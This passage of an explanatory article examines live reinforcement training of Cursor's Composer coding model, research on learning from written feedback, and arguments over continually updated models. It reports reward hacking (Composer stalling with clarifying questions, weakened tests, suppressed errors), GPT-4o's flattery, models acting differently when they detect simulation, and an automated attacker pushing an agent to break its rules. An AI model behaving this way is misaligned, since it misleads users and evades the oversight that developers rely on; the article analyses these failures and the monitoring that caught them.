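In a second, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate.

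Cursor hasn't published the new formula, but a simple example shows the difficulty. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, editing has a higher expected reward than asking only when the chance of success is above 50%. A penalty of 0.2 for each question lowers that threshold to 40%, but because it applies to every question, it also discourages useful ones. A better reward would have to distinguish questions that changed what the agent did from those that only delayed the work.

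### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also "harder for the model to get away with". Cheating in a simulation produces a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

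That last point is true by definition, but the condition is hard to meet, and Composer's reward didn't meet it in either case of hacking. A broken tool call might well have annoyed a user, but that couldn't affect training while Cursor was discarding the example. In the second case, Cursor's staff caught the problem by watching the rate of edits, which wasn't part of the reward. Users' complaints can help engineers find a flaw, but they don't correct the model unless the reward reflects them.

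The claim still has some merit. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment, and try tricks there that they wouldn't use in production. Live training removes that gap between simulation and production. Users are also likely to notice an agent that keeps asking questions or leaves a task unfinished.

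Users are much less likely to notice a weakened test or a suppressed error message than a hack that annoys them. When a hack pleases them, as GPT-4o's flattery did, their reactions make it worse. Live users therefore seem to make annoying hacks harder to sustain, but not hidden or pleasant ones. They also have to work with the faulty agent while the developer looks for the cause, whereas a hack in a simulation wastes only computing time.

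Monitoring also matters when models are trained on simulated tasks. In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company warned that this training had led to more reward hacking, which it found using monitoring agents.

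Cursor deserves credit for publishing its failures, but its accounts aren't always complete. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* reported that when Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that it had built the model from Kimi 2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss". The omission isn't directly relevant to the A/B test of Composer 1.5, but it is a reason to want outside measurements.

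### Why Cursor still trains mostly in simulation

Live training is the last step in making Composer. Cursor first trains an existing model on large amounts of code, then uses simulated tasks to teach it to reason and use tools. Cassano explains that the model has to be good before live training can start, because users would abandon a bad one and so provide no feedback.

A model also learns more from each task in simulation, because it can make 16 or 128 attempts at one problem, while a real request allows only one. Cassano also calls live training "pretty inefficient" because Cursor has to wait for users to react to one checkpoint before it can train the next if it wants to keep its data on-policy, which leaves expensive chips idle. In simulation, the company overlaps training with new attempts and accepts slightly old data in return.

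Longer tasks will delay feedback further. Composer now gets it within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects feedback to be less frequent and clearer once its agents work for hours at a time.

Suppose users now react to an edit every ten minutes and later react only to a finished job every three hours. Cursor would get one eighteenth as many reactions. It could learn something new from each one, such as whether all the edits work together, but would learn less about which step was at fault. Cassano has worked to shorten the training cycle but expects to have to lengthen it again. With a five-hour cycle, a six-hour task would still be running when the checkpoint that started it was replaced.

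### Learning from a correction

Reducing a user's response to a single reward discards most of what the user said. For example, "You should have checked the file first" is a complaint, but it also identifies the missing step. Several methods from 2026 are designed to use this information.

Cursor trains Composer 2.5 with a version of the idea. If the model calls a nonexistent tool in the middle of a long task, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities the model gives to its possible next steps, and Cursor trains the model to move towards these new probabilities when the hint is absent. The update therefore applies to the mistake instead of being spread over the whole trajectory.

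*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes such hints from users' messages. It trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on whatever follows each of the agent's actions, such as a user's reply or a program error. A second model, the judge, scores the action as 1, 0 or −1. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also rewrites it as a hint.

The hint changes the model's probabilities, and the log of the ratio gives the direction of training:

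Δ = log π(token | input and hint) − log π(token | input).

Suppose a user objects to bold headings, and the model starts its reply with one 60% of the time without the hint and 5% with it. Δ is then log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so training makes the heading less likely. The researchers limit Δ to between −1 and 1 in this experiment so that one strange hint can't change the model too much. Each token gets its own Δ, while the judge's score applies to the whole reply.

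To test the method, the researchers had a language model play three users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply suited the user three sessions in a row.

| | Three users share one model | Separate model for each user |
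|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Memory system (Mem0), no training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints helped a lot when combined with scores, but learning from hints alone was slow because many messages don't contain a correction. Training beat the memory system only when the users shared a model. When each user had a separate model, the two were about equal, except that memory was clearly faster for the student (13.4 sessions against 19.2). Each preference would fit in a one-line note, which favours memory, but the three users' wishes didn't conflict much, which favours a shared model. The student's case also shows that an agent can learn exactly what its user wants even when a teacher would object.

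Wang and colleagues also used the judge to score individual steps in longer tasks. Adding these scores to the final result raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 on a tool-use test, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. These gains modestly support using each step's immediate consequences to divide credit among steps.

### Turning experience into lessons

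Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, do without rewards altogether. Their model first reads its own past trajectories and writes down general lessons. It then acts as a teacher, with the lessons in its input, for a copy of itself that can't see them. The copy writes a reply y to a situation x, and training reduces the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's at each token:

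loss = average over tokens of KL( π(·|x, y so far) ‖ π_teacher(·|lessons, x, y so far) ).

KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Because the copy writes the replies, the training is on-policy. Developers can run this training on their own machines from recorded sessions, without access to the user's computer. They then release the improved model to users and repeat the process.

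The researchers tested this on two small puzzle games without telling the models the rules. In Sokoban, a player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. A 4-billion-parameter model solved the following shares of puzzles.

| What the model learned from | In its input | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% | |
| Raw trajectories | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Written lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |

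Raw records barely helped, while lessons nearly tripled the success rate. In the other game, Frozen Lake, a smaller model rose from 7.3% to 31.1% with lessons from its own play, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model. Lessons seem to work better when they fit what the model can already do. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training method itself can transfer knowledge between models of different sizes. The method also mostly preserved the model's ability to follow unrelated instructions, which declined when the researchers trained it on the teacher's replies instead of its own.

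General lessons are easier to learn from a game with fixed rules than from software projects, which differ from one another. A coding agent might conclude from three projects that a certain test always fails for harmless reasons, and be wrong about the fourth. Once that lesson is in the agent's weights, a programmer can't simply delete it as they could a written note.

Fallah and colleagues built CLaaS, a system that learns from one attempt at each situation. In the test, an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model went through 100 scenarios in five groups, and only a small adapter was trained. A second model tried to persuade the agent to break its rules, and changed its attacks as the agent improved. The table shows how often the agent kept to its rules.

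| | Scenarios not yet seen | All scenarios, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the input | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| PPO, trained on scores | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation, trained on text feedback | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The final column includes scenarios that the agent had trained on, so the middle column better shows how it handles new situations. Text feedback gives by far the best results in both columns. Putting past examples in the input didn't help here, unlike in the OpenClaw experiment, perhaps because examples of old attacks offer little protection against new ones.

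CLaaS also reused old trajectories, which is appealing when each situation occurs only once. With one of the score-based methods, keeping each trajectory for up to 25 updates improved the results, but keeping it for 50 made training collapse. Self-distillation could still use trajectories kept that long. Old trajectories can therefore be reused to some extent despite the noise in off-policy estimates, but the limit depends on the training method.

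All three experiments used fairly small models, with simulated users, simple games or an automated attacker. They are good evidence that a written correction contains more useful information than a score, but they don't show that an agent would correctly interpret corrections from thousands of real programmers or ignore the wrong ones.

### The argument over continual updating

Behdin and colleagues say that a deployed system should keep learning if it receives regular feedback, gets worse without intervention, and would be too slow or costly to fix by periodic retraining. They argue that a policy that was safe last year may not be safe now because the world has changed, and that human intervention has risks of its own. This is their reply to the objection that a fixed model is safer because people can test it thoroughly.

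The paper limits its argument to cases where the feedback "exists and can be trusted", and acknowledges that rewards may be sparse or delayed. Tab comes close to meeting this condition. Composer's hacks show how easily a longer task can fail it, even when the company has plenty of data. Composer also learns less independently than the paper's ideal system, which decides for itself when and how to update. Cursor's engineers define the reward, and every checkpoint must pass tests before release. Those controls allowed the company to fix the hacks.

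*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues against continual updating on certification grounds. People rely on a released model because of its benchmark results, security reviews and compatibility tests, all of which describe one particular set of weights. A new checkpoint every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year. By the time an outside reviewer finished a week-long review, Cursor would have replaced the model more than 30 times.

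Automatic tests partly address this, because Cursor can run them on each checkpoint. But they catch only the problems someone thought to measure, and many small changes could each pass while adding up to a large one. A developer could reduce this risk by comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed, fully reviewed version as well as with the previous one. It could also periodically send the updates to outside reviewers and return to the last approved version if they found a problem.

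### How far other developers go

An agent can learn from use without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning for agents as updating the weights, the memories and skills stored outside them, or both. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents whose weights stay frozen while feedback from deployment changes the memories and skills available to the model. This avoids the certification problem for the weights, but a new memory can still change what the agent does.

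OpenAI and Meta have also trained models on users' reactions, but releasing updated models several times a day is much rarer. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues said that most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid ratings and gave users a new model only every few months. Cassano recommends that any company with a product and plenty of AI usage train its own models, but Cassano's company has already built the systems needed to do so.

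Cursor also wants to adapt Composer to individual organizations, whose code may differ from everyone else's, but data will be a constraint. If a company has 100 programmers who each give an agent 20 tasks a day, at 100,000 tokens per task, it produces 200 million tokens a day. It would take five days to collect one billion tokens, and Cursor uses billions in each five-hour cycle. For a group that small, written notes are probably a better starting point.
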